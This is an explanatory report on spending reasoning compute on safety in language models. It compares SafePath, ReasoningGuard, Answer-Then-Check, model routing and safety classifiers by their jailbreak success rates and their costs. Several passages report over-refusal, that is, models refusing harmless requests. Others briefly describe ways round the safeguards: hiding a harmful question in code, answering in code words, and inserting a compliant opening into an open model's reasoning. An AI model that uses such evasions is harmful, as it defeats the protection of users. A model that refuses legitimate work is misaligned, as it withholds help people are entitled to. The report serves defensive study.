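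Answers that followed the same chain were much more alike than answers that followed different chains. With the chain fixed, gpt-oss-20b's answers hardly varied. The chain therefore helps determine the outcome, at least on prompts where the model is inconsistent. This is compatible with the Princeton predictor's accuracy, since a predictor can do well across thousands of prompts while failing to predict the outcome on the inconsistent ones.

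Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at 32 prompts per model for which the choice of chain almost completely determined the outcome. They kept the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. The outcome settled gradually with gpt-oss-20b, but often after one sentence with a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

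One example prompt asked for help with identity theft and stolen credit cards. When the Llama model's chain began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", it refused in all 15 runs. When the chain began with the model trying to work out how someone might do it, the answers averaged 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. The two openings mean nearly the same thing, so the chain affected the answer through an accident of wording and not because the model weighed the harm.

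*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) found an even earlier turning point in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The internal signal associated with refusal was present while the models processed a harmful prompt but dropped sharply at the first token they generated, usually "Okay" or "Alright". Replacing that token with "Safety" reduced the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

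Changing the first token has a large effect, which is consistent with the Princeton finding that the token's text predicts almost nothing. If nearly every chain starts with the same word, that word cannot distinguish refusals from compliances, so a researcher who relied on prediction alone would have missed the effect.

The improvement also came with more refusals of harmless requests. When Yang and colleagues tested a longer opening, "Let's think about safety first", the 8-billion-parameter model's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 22.4%. Qwen3-8B's rate rose less, from 1.6% to 6.0%, while its attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 39.8% to 18.4%. Some developers might accept that tradeoff. Yang's *The Cost of Thinking*, which used a similar opening, may have missed the same rise in over-refusal.

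A general instruction to think is less effective. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts produced only small, mixed changes in models with different kinds of safety training. What the models had learned to write in their refusals mattered more.

### Both error rates in larger models

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) covers larger and better-known models. It compares five reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same companies. Each of the three runs used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts that sound alarming.

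| Reasoning model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Non-reasoning model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 14% | DeepSeek V3 | 78% | 24% |
| QwQ 32B | 78% | 4% | Qwen 2.5 72B | 75% | 3% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 49% | GPT-4.1 Mini | 90% | 7% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 89% | 46% | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 95% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 39% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% | 32% |

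The study's calibration score is the share of harmful prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. Of the 17 models, o4-mini ranked third for refusing harmful prompts but sixteenth for calibration. It scored 0.47, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.83.

DeepSeek R1 was the only reasoning model clearly better calibrated than its counterpart, and it had lower rates of both errors. Even this result is somewhat fragile. The main tests always used each model's most likely next token. When the researchers sampled tokens more randomly, as many products do, R1 refused 28% of harmless prompts instead of 14%, although they used only 50 such prompts.

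Most of these pairs differ in more than thinking, as do o1 and GPT-4o, whose XSTest scores also favoured the reasoning model. The Qwen3 comparison better isolates the effect of thinking because both versions come from the same base model, and the thinking version was worse on both kinds of prompt. In 79% of the cases where only the thinking version was wrong, its chain of thought had treated the decision as difficult and discussed both sides.

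When o4-mini was told to answer without reasoning, its calibration score fell from 0.45 to 0.22, so thinking appears to have helped it, even though GPT-4.1 Mini did better than o4-mini with thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed under the same instruction, and five other reasoning models kept thinking despite it. Reserving compute changes how much a given model thinks, so the relevant comparison is within the same model. On that comparison, the case for protecting o4-mini's thinking is stronger than the table suggests, though the evidence comes from a single run.

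The best evidence that thinking can reduce both kinds of error comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The company generated 70,000 harmful prompts, many with disguised intent, and 70,000 harmless ones, many with elaborate explanations that might arouse suspicion. It tested four models on these prompts with and without extended thinking.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts, without extended thinking | With it | Harmless prompts refused, without extended thinking | With it |
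|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.75% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.87% | 0.58% | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56% | 1.65% | 11.69% | 5.32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.95% | 1.81% | 7.15% | 4.87% |

With thinking, both Opus models improved on both measures by more than the margins of error. Sonnet 4.5 refused less than half as many harmless prompts, while its rate of unsafe answers hardly changed. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused fewer harmless prompts but gave almost twice as many unsafe answers, which resembles the move towards compliance in three of the Princeton models.

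In one harmless prompt, a medical student described a hospital placement in great detail and asked about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 treated the detail as a possible cover story and declined, while Opus 4.6 focused on the question and answered it. Thinking could help a model separate the story from the request in such cases, but Anthropic attributes the different responses here to the models, not to the thinking mode.

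The Opus results are a good reason not to apply the Princeton conclusion to every model. But the gains are small in absolute terms. For Opus 4.6, they amount to about 14 fewer unsafe answers per 10,000 harmful prompts and 4 fewer refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic also generated these prompts artificially, so rates in real use may differ.

### A test that a developer can run

A developer can combine the methods of these studies to test a model before paying for a reservation:

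1. Collect several hundred pairs of prompts. Each pair should contain a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject and in similar words, such as how to enter a neighbour's locked house unnoticed and how to get into your own. Include jailbreaks and disguised requests. Choose difficult prompts by looking at another model's mistakes, because selecting prompts that this model failed without thinking would make thinking look better than it is.
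2. Generate several complete chains for each prompt at the effort setting that most customers use. Cut copies of each chain at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length. End the thinking stage there, and sample several answers from each copy and from the full chain.
3. Record refusal and harm separately. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a safety classifier judged only 62% of one model's non-refusals to unsafe prompts as harmful.
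4. Compare both error rates at every cut with the rates at 0%, and count how many prompts changed in each direction.
5. Repeat the test with the proposed reservation in place. For comparison, give the model the same number of extra tokens without directing them at harm.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, grade each answer by what it provides, because a model may say it is refusing and then provide the material anyway. An external safety filter blocked 2% of the requests in their study. A developer should count such blocks separately, since they provide no evidence about the model's thinking.

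Customers usually can't edit a commercial model's hidden chain of thought. They can compare effort settings instead, but the result will be less precise because the effort setting affects more than thinking.

In the following invented example, two models answer 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Each figure is the number of prompts on which most of a model's answers were wrong.

| Thinking kept | Model A: harmful answered | Model A: harmless refused | Model B: harmful answered | Model B: harmless refused |
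|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 20% | 26 | 34 | 26 | 13 |
| 100% | 24 | 36 | 24 | 12 |

On harmful prompts, thinking lowers the attack success rate of both models from 20% to 12%, so a test that used only those prompts would miss the difference between them. Model A makes 60 mistakes with or without thinking, because it gives 16 fewer harmful answers but 16 more unnecessary refusals. A stricter instruction might have achieved the same. Model B's mistakes fall from 60 to 36, so thinking has improved its judgement. Most of that gain comes in the first fifth of the chain of thought, and guaranteeing compute for the rest would add little.

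The number of prompts that changed helps to show whether an improvement could be chance. Suppose thinking corrected 10 of model B's mistakes on harmless prompts and introduced 2 new ones. A rough test is:

(corrected − introduced) / √(corrected + introduced) = (10 − 2) / √12 ≈ 2.3

A result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 5 errors corrected and 3 introduced, the result would be only 0.7, so the developer would need to test more prompts.

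If thinking reduces one kind of error and increases the other, the developer has to decide how much each matters. In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, o4-mini refuses many prompts unnecessarily, but weighting harmful prompts nine times as heavily as harmless ones brings it level with GPT-4.1 Mini. That weighting may be reasonable for a model that can give dangerous biological advice, but it probably isn't for a homework helper.

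The developer should also run the test on ordinary traffic. In the same study, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini both made no mistakes when the alarming but harmless prompts were replaced with 25 real user questions that had set off a moderation filter. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between them, but if reserving compute helps only on specially written prompts, it may not justify the extra compute on every request.

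## Choosing where the safety compute goes

If tests show that thinking about harm improves a model's decisions, the developer still has to choose where that thinking should happen. It could come at the start of the chain of thought, partway through, or just before the answer, or a different model could do it. The choice affects how much compute the thinking takes, how well the model understands the request by then, and who can cut the thinking short.

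### An opening sentence about safety

The option that uses the least compute is to start the chain of thought with a safety reminder. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The models learned to begin their reasoning about harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first", which takes eight tokens. The training covered only those tokens, not the reasoning that followed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training used 40 harmful prompts and 40 maths problems and took a minute and a half.

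The paper reports that this cut the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks against the 8-billion-parameter model from 52.6% to 8.8%, a relative reduction of 83.3%. The PAIR attack still succeeded 26.3% of the time, down from 95.0%, even though the model repeated the safety phrase more than eight times per attempt on average. On maths and science tests, the trained 8-billion-parameter model took 6.4% longer than the original, while the 7-billion-parameter model was 12.2% faster.

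Training makes a model tend to use the phrase but doesn't guarantee that it will. The software that runs the model can guarantee it by inserting the phrase itself, with no training. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, inserting the phrase lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score on StrongREJECT from 37.3% to 9.8%, whereas training lowered it to zero. Insertion guarantees only the phrase's eight tokens, and the model still generates everything after them. The method also needs access to the chain of thought, which customers of most commercial models don't have. On an open model, an attacker has the same access and can insert an opening in which the model agrees to help.

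The wording has to leave open whether the request is harmful. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model to begin with "I think it's a harmful request" instead, it gave fewer harmful answers, but it also started to treat maths problems as dangerous and scored 47.6% on a maths test, compared with 84.0% with the original phrase.

The timing of the reminder also matters. When the researchers put a reminder at the end of the reasoning, again without training, harmfulness scores were 30.4 and 18.1 points higher than with the opening phrase. This implies that the closing reminder lowered scores by only about 4 and 9 points compared with no reminder. The result is evidence against adding a short safety check after the main reasoning, at least in a model that has not learned how to use one.

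The paper's safety tests do not cover refusals of harmless requests, but *ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured them for the same trained models. On harmless XSTest prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 30%, up from 2% before the training, and the 8-billion-parameter model refused 40%, up from none. Inserting the phrase without training led to fewer refusals, at 14% and 8% respectively. Every score is an even percentage, which suggests a sample of only 50 prompts, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. *First Token Matters* found a similar problem with the same phrase.

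### A reflection partway through

A reminder in the first sentence comes before the model has worked out what the user wants. Wang and colleagues' method, ReasoningGuard, adds the reminder after the model has restated the request. It finds this point using the model's attention scores, which measure how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. From a stretch of up to 25 tokens, it picks the token that later tokens draw on most. In the researchers' tests, this token usually marked where the model stopped restating the question and began to work on it.

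The software inserts a short passage there that reminds the model to be responsible and ends with "should I even be answering this?" It then generates ten continuations, measures each one's attention to the inserted passage, and keeps the one with the most. With these settings, the extra sampling adds at most about 250 tokens.

Across six tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 46.4% to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 41.8% to 5.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Each token took 5% and 9% longer to generate, respectively. In one of the weaker results, the protected 8-billion-parameter model still complied with 52.3% of requests when the researchers applied PAIR to SorryBench, a broader set of harmful requests.

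The researchers also inserted the same passage at three different points in the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The last column combines performance on harmful and harmless XSTest prompts, and 1 is the best possible score.

| Where the passage went | SorryBench requests answered | Combined XSTest score |
|---|---|---|
| At the very beginning | 24% | 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 45% | 0.84 |
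| Where the attention scores indicated | 16% | 0.81 |

Waiting helped the model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. One harmless prompt asked how to "steal the show on stage". With ReasoningGuard, the model stopped to consider whether to answer, identified the prompt as a request for performance tips and gave some. A rival method, which opened the reasoning with a statement about being respectful and honest, led the model to refuse.

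The paper says that ReasoningGuard avoids excessive refusals, but its detailed results show four models refusing more harmless XSTest prompts with it than without protection. The 7-billion-parameter model fully refused 36% of these prompts, up from 2%. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 8%, and two larger models refused 8% and 6%, all up from zero. These results fit the Princeton finding that inserted safety steps mostly change how often a model refuses.

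ReasoningGuard guarantees that the passage appears and that the model generates something after it. It can still fail if the model reflects and then reasons its way to complying. Only someone who runs the model can use ReasoningGuard, because it depends on attention scores that commercial services don't provide.

### A check of the drafted answer

A jailbreak can disguise a harmful question, but the answer is useful to the attacker only if it contains the harmful information. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Hong Kong Baptist University, therefore introduces a method called Answer-Then-Check. In its hidden reasoning, the model writes a summary, one to five sentences long, of the answer it would give and compares it with its safety policies. It then writes either a full answer or a refusal.

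The researchers built about 80,000 training examples. They had to use an uncensored model to draft answers to the harmful questions because ordinary models refused. They also trained a version with reinforcement learning, which rewarded safe drafts and safe final answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model that originally wrote no long chain of thought. For comparison, it includes the same model with Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, filtering its answers.

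| Version | Attack success, average of eight tests | PAIR attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average score in maths, coding and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 74% | 6.4% | 61.9% |
| With Llama Guard as a filter | 22% | 49% | 6.4% | 61.6% |
| Answer-Then-Check | 10% | 30% | 2.8% | 59.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning | 1% | 3% | 0.8% | 57.6% |

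Unlike the two insertion methods, Answer-Then-Check reduced both kinds of error. Llama Guard also graded the attack results and supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, so the last version might have learned just to score well with that grader. This is less worrying because two other graders gave it similarly high scores.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the check, because the training also taught the model about jailbreaks and safety policies. A version trained on 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, without the draft and check, still failed 28% of the time, so the format seems to help. But Cao and colleagues' own version of deliberative alignment resisted 90.0% of jailbreaks of two kinds, compared with 93.3% for Answer-Then-Check without reinforcement learning. Checking a draft may be only slightly better than reasoning about the rules in the usual way.

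Training was essential in either case. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to reflect on safety without any new training, the models resisted only 76% and 80% of the same jailbreaks. The weak results from SafePath's closing reminder also suggest that training is needed. The training set can be small, since 500 examples worked about as well as the full set.

The check slows the model most on harmless requests. On a set of maths problems, it raised the running time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by a third, from 58 to 77 seconds. On harmful requests, the time fell from 177 to 46 seconds because the model wrote short refusals instead of long harmful answers. The researchers also trained an adaptive version that skips the check on ordinary questions. It took 62 seconds on the maths problems and was about as safe overall. However, the model itself classifies which questions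 are ordinary, so the check is no longer guaranteed.

Another weakness is that the draft may contain the material the check is meant to stop, so a developer has to hide the draft from users or, as in the reinforcement-learning version, train the model to write safe drafts. For an agent, a check before the final answer may also come too late, because the agent could already have sent an email or deleted a file. The model would need to check each risky action before taking it.

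### Sending the conversation to another model

A developer can also leave the first model's reasoning as it is and switch models when a conversation becomes sensitive. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would route some conversations to reasoning models, as part of the company's work on mental and emotional distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism* reports OpenAI's explanation that these models, which it trained with deliberative alignment, respond more safely and consistently and resist manipulation better.

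By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog that the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Turley described a broader form of routing than OpenAI had originally announced. As The Decoder noted, OpenAI had first presented routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", and it now covered emotional topics in general. The replacement model also no longer had to be a reasoning model. It could be a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care, and users had found one called "gpt-5-chat-safety". This routing guarantees that a flagged message goes to a model OpenAI considers more suitable, but it doesn't guarantee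 that the model will spend any thinking tokens on harm.

Many of the complaints were about the lack of notice. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that the model could change mid-conversation without the user noticing. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by the pseudonymous user lex-au, cited technical data from ChatGPT as evidence that the service was silently redirecting messages without consent. Others objected to the caution itself. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children and making the service worse.

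These complaints matter for safety as well as customer satisfaction. Someone who chose a particular model to talk to about a bereavement may be upset by a sudden change of tone, and may stop confiding in it or move to a less careful service. Telling users about each switch would address the secrecy, but it might make the interruption more obvious.

Turley's statement doesn't include figures for how many messages the system switched or how much harm it prevented, so the benefit is hard to judge. The cost should be modest if only a small share of messages go to a more expensive model. The main technical risk is that the router will misjudge messages. If it misses a message that needs more care, the user gets the ordinary model with no extra thought, and if it is too sensitive, harmless conversations get unwanted caution.

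### A separate safety model

In the last arrangement, the original model still writes the answer, but a second model reviews the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, the company's internal reasoning model for this. It reads a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about whether the content breaks the policy, and gives a verdict. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. An ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and needs retraining when the rules change, but OpenAI can give Safety Reasoner a new policy without retraining it.

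Reviewing everything this way would be slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews in areas such as biology and self-harm. The company tunes them to catch nearly everything relevant, even if they also flag a lot of harmless material. A false alarm only leads to a Safety Reasoner review. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs while the user is already reading the answer, and OpenAI steps in if the review finds a problem. This avoids a delay, but the user may see harmful material before the review ends. For images and Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step and can block it in real time.

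Other developers can use the same approach through gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) measured how often each model applied several policies to the same content without a mistake. Safety Reasoner did so 52.2% of the time, the larger safeguard model 46.3% and GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%. The scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model that judged each of six policies correctly 90% of the time would get all six right only about 53% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

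OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The safeguard models also have low, medium and high effort settings, so operators can reduce their reasoning just as customers can reduce the main model's. Operators have an incentive to do this because shorter reasoning is faster. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), unrestricted reasoning made safety classifiers 170.7% slower, compared with 34.9% when the reasoning was limited to one sentence.

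#### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that Anthropic trained, using a written list of rules, to screen for dangerous material. These models added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

That system had one classifier for the user's input and another that read only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. An attacker could scatter a harmful question through computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The output looked harmless when read without the question. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with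 the conversation that led to it. It was more robust but used about 50% more compute than the old system.

They then reduced the cost in two steps. First, they put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange. If the large one costs 1 unit, the average cost is:

1/3 + (10% × 1) ≈ 0.43 units

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that total because it has to read everything. To save much more, the researchers needed a first stage that took less compute, so they used a linear probe. The probe, similar in form to the predictor that Ri and colleagues used to forecast refusals, turns the numbers that represent the text inside the main model into a probability of harm. The main model has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds almost no compute.

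The table compares the designs. The compute figures are calculated from the ratios in the paper, and the last column is based on attempts by paid testers to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Design | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 1 | 18.7 |
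| One exchange classifier | About 1.5 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | About 0.28 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a probe combined with a classifier | Less than 0.04 | Lowest of the four |

Newer models and more efficient software also contributed to the savings. Upgrading the large classifier alone cut its compute use to a third, which would take the figure from about 1.5 to 0.5. The small classifier and other changes account only for the further drop to 0.28. The weakness rates are imprecise because testers found only two serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier and five in the two-stage system.

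The final design flagged 0.05% of real traffic. That is 500 in a million conversations, compared with 3,800 extra refusals at the 2025 rate. If the 2025 overhead of 23.7% is a fair starting point, the new system would add less than 1% to the main model's compute. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different models.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single jailbreak that made the protected model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected one. But this result covers only a narrow group of weapons-related harms, and a developer would need other classifiers for fraud, harassment or self-harm. Expert testers had found such jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, with a lot of work and automated tools.

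A filter that can only block also can't replace a bad answer with a better one. Cao and colleagues point out that someone who asks about self-harm may need a supportive reply, and that a flat refusal could make things worse. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by using Safety Reasoner's verdict to decide how ChatGPT should respond.

### What the 16% figure counts

In its account of Safety Reasoner, OpenAI wrote that the "fraction of total compute devoted to safety reasoning" had been as high as 16% in some recent launches, which looks like a precedent for reserving compute. The figure almost certainly refers to compute spent by Safety Reasoner, since it comes at the end of a passage about that tool. OpenAI does not name the launches or define total compute. The 16% is the top of a range, so the usual share could be much lower. OpenAI says it often begins a launch with stricter policies and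 relatively large amounts of safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks.

The 16% is the share of compute that OpenAI used for Safety Reasoner, and it doesn't commit the company to using that much again. It also doesn't measure how much of the answering model's own thinking goes to possible harms. Safety Reasoner's share would be the same even if ChatGPT wrote an answer without using a single token to consider them. The figure therefore doesn't support reserving 16% of every chain of thought, because it measures compute used outside the answering model.

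Anthropic reports safety compute as an addition to the main model's compute, while OpenAI reports it as a share of the total. Anthropic's 23.7% addition is 23.7/123.7, or about 19%, of the total, compared with 16% for OpenAI's Safety Reasoner at its peak. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers may therefore have taken a slightly larger share, assuming that both companies count compute in similar ways.

We can also tell little from an overall share about how much safety compute any single request gets. Suppose Safety Reasoner uses 16% of total compute but reviews only one exchange in ten, and all exchanges take the same compute to answer. Each reviewed exchange would then get nearly twice as much compute for safety review as for its answer, and the other nine would get no review. That may be a sensible way to use the compute, but it is quite different from giving every request a 16% share.

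### Comparing the placements

The measured effects can't be ranked directly because the researchers used different models and attacks, but the placements differ in how well they would work as a guarantee.

A separate safety model is the easiest option to protect from cost cutting by customers, because the main model's effort setting does not affect it. An attacker who persuades the main model to think less does not shorten the safety review either. A well-designed safety model also adds very few refusals. But the developer can still weaken it without telling anyone, and it does not improve the main model's own judgement.

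Answer-Then-Check has the best evidence of improving that judgement, but it relies on the model to carry out the check. A developer could train the main model to check its drafts and use a classifier that needs little compute to catch what it misses. The insertion methods are harder to recommend for a model that already refuses most harmful requests, because the unnecessary refusals they add would probably outweigh the benefit.

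None of the five is easy to verify from outside. Customers can send test prompts and see what the service blocks, but they can't work out from that how much compute the developer used.

| Placement | Does it survive a low effort setting? | Can an outsider verify it? | Does it add refusals of harmless requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence (SafePath) | The sentence does if software inserts it; the reasoning after it may shrink | Only if the reasoning is visible | Yes: from 2% to 30% and from 0% to 40% in two trained models |
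| Reflection partway through (ReasoningGuard) | Only if the model thinks long enough to reach the insertion point | Only if the reasoning is visible | Yes: from 2% to 36% and from 0% to 8% in two small models |
| Check of a draft (Answer-Then-Check) | Uncertain; a model under pressure to be brief could skip it | Not if the developer hides the draft and check | No: refusals fell from 6.4% to 2.8% in one model |
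| Routing to another model (ChatGPT, 2025) | Probably, if the router overrides the user's choice of model | Partly; users could ask which model was active | Unknown; some users complained of too much caution |
| Separate safety model (Safety Reasoner, Constitutional Classifiers) | Yes, though the developer can cut the safety model's own compute | Partly; outsiders can test what it blocks but not what it spends | Slightly: 0.38 percentage points for Anthropic's 2025 system; its successor flagged 0.05% of traffic |

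## Deciding how much to reserve, and for which requests

After choosing where safety deliberation should happen, a developer has to decide how much compute to reserve for it. The developer can reserve a proportional share, set a floor, or allocate compute adaptively, giving each request an amount that depends on how risky it looks. Adaptive allocation doesn't guarantee any safety deliberation, so a request that looks harmless may get none.

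Reserving a share of the thinking tokens is the easiest of these options to reject, because the reserve shrinks when a customer lowers the effort setting, even though the request is as dangerous as before. A 10% share of 4,000 thinking tokens is 400 tokens, but if the model thinks for only 400 tokens, the share falls to 40. A floor of 400 tokens would not shrink, but it would fill the whole chain of thought at the lower setting. The developer would therefore have to add it to the ordinary thinking, and the customer would pay for 800 tokens instead of 400.

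A share can also reserve too much. A hard maths problem that takes 40,000 thinking tokens would get 4,000 for considering harm, even though there is almost no harm to consider. Shares make more sense for agents, because a longer task usually involves more actions that could do damage. Even for agents, a fixed check before each risky action would match the risk more closely.

### What a safety token is worth

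How large a floor should be depends on the value of computation, which researchers have studied since the 1960s. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson pointed out in 1968 that choosing what to compute is itself a decision with benefits and drawbacks, and I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea in computer chess. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program that uses it to play the board game Othello. A computation's value is the improvement it is expected to make to the final decision, minus a penalty for the resources it uses. The program keeps running the computation with the highest value and stops when none has a value above zero.

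This can save a lot of computation. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) describes a later version of the program that won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, while examining about one-sixtieth as many positions. Part of the saving came from skipping positions that could not change the choice of move. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same principle to chains of thought.

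Safety deliberation, likewise, is worth paying for only if it might change what the model does. The expected cost of one request weighs that benefit against the price:

C(t) = h·H·a(t) + (1 − h)·R·o(t) + k·t

- t is the number of safety tokens, meaning thinking tokens spent on safety deliberation.
- h is the chance that the request is harmful, and H is the loss from a harmful answer.
- a(t) is the attack success rate after t safety tokens.
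- R is the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless request, and o(t) is the over-refusal rate after t safety tokens.
- k is the price of one token.

The formula adds the expected harm, the expected loss from wrong refusals and the price of the tokens. The best reservation is the value of t that minimizes this total. An extra token is worth reserving as long as it reduces the sum of the first two terms by more than its price, k.

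### A worked example

All the numbers in this example except the token price are invented. A harmful answer costs $200. With no safety tokens, attacks succeed 10% of the time, and that rate halves with every 500 added. The over-refusal rate stays the same however long the model thinks, so it doesn't affect the choice. Tokens cost $10 per million, the output price that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists for that model. One request in 1,000 is harmful, so h is 0.1%.

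| Safety tokens per request | Expected harm per million requests | Token cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 40 | $18,920 | $400 | $19,320 |
| 400 | $11,490 | $4,000 | $15,490 |
| 735 | $7,220 | $7,350 | $14,570 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 2,000 | $1,250 | $20,000 | $21,250 |

The total is lowest at about 735 tokens, and anything from 500 to 1,000 tokens costs at most 3% more than that minimum. But a 2,000-token reservation would be worse than none. The table also shows that when a customer's effort setting cuts a 10% share from 400 tokens to 40, it saves $3,600 in safety tokens but adds about $7,430 in expected harm.

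With these assumptions, the best reservation is:

t = 500 × log₂[h × H × 10% × 0.693 / (500 × k)]

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If the number in square brackets is below 1, the best reservation is zero. Doubling the chance of harm or the loss from it adds 500 tokens, and doubling the token price takes 500 away. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, derived a solution of the same form for problems such as a medical diagnosis, where more analysis improves the decision but delay hurts the patient. In one of their examples, doubling the cost of delay cut the best thinking time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23.

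The next table shows the best amount of compute to reserve at three levels of risk and three token prices. OpenAI charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $40 (Willison, 2026).

| Chance that the request is harmful | Best reservation at $0.50 | At $10 | At $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,240 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2,900 tokens | 735 tokens | 0 |
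| 5%, in a group that a screening system has flagged | 5,720 tokens | 3,560 tokens | 2,560 tokens |

The comparison between prices is rough, because a token of thinking probably does less good in a cheap model than in an expensive one. A developer's own cost per token may also be well below its list price. The comparison between rows is more useful. At $10 per million tokens, the best reservation is zero for the safest requests and several thousand tokens for the flagged group, so no single minimum suits both.

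A developer who doesn't know how quickly attack success falls can still calculate an upper limit on the floor. At h = 0.1%, a request with no safety tokens has an expected harm of 2 cents. Thinking can't prevent more harm than that, and 2 cents buys 2,000 tokens, so a floor above 2,000 tokens would cost more than it could save. At h = 0.01%, the limit is 200 tokens. Hay and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. They showed that a system that chooses its computations optimally will perform, on average, no more than the value of perfect information divided by the cost per computation. If thinking could also prevent wrong refusals, the developer should add their expected cost to the 2 cents.

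### When the assumptions change

The best reservation depends heavily on the shape of a(t). If attacks succeed 10% of the time however long the model thinks, more thinking adds token costs without reducing the expected harm. The best reservation is then zero, even if a harmful answer costs $10 million. Wu and colleagues measured a nearly flat a(t) for openly harmful requests to small open models.

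The curve can also have more than one low point, as in some of OpenAI's tests on the o1 models. A developer who added tokens only until the curve started to rise could then stop at a low point that isn't the lowest. Horvitz and Breese recommend comparing several amounts in such cases.

In Wu and colleagues' tests of QwQ-32B, prompt injection attacks succeeded about 65% of the time with 100 thinking tokens and about 25% with 16,000. If the rate falls by the same proportion each time the tokens double, and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the best amount is about 1,500 tokens. Attacks would still succeed about 39% of the time. The best amount of thinking can therefore be far from safe, in which case a developer should look for a better model or block the risky action.

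Over-refusal can cancel the benefit. If a wrong refusal costs $1 and every 500 safety tokens add one percentage point to the over-refusal rate, each token adds twice its own price in wrong refusals. The best reservation in the main example then falls from 735 tokens to zero. The effect is large because 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless.

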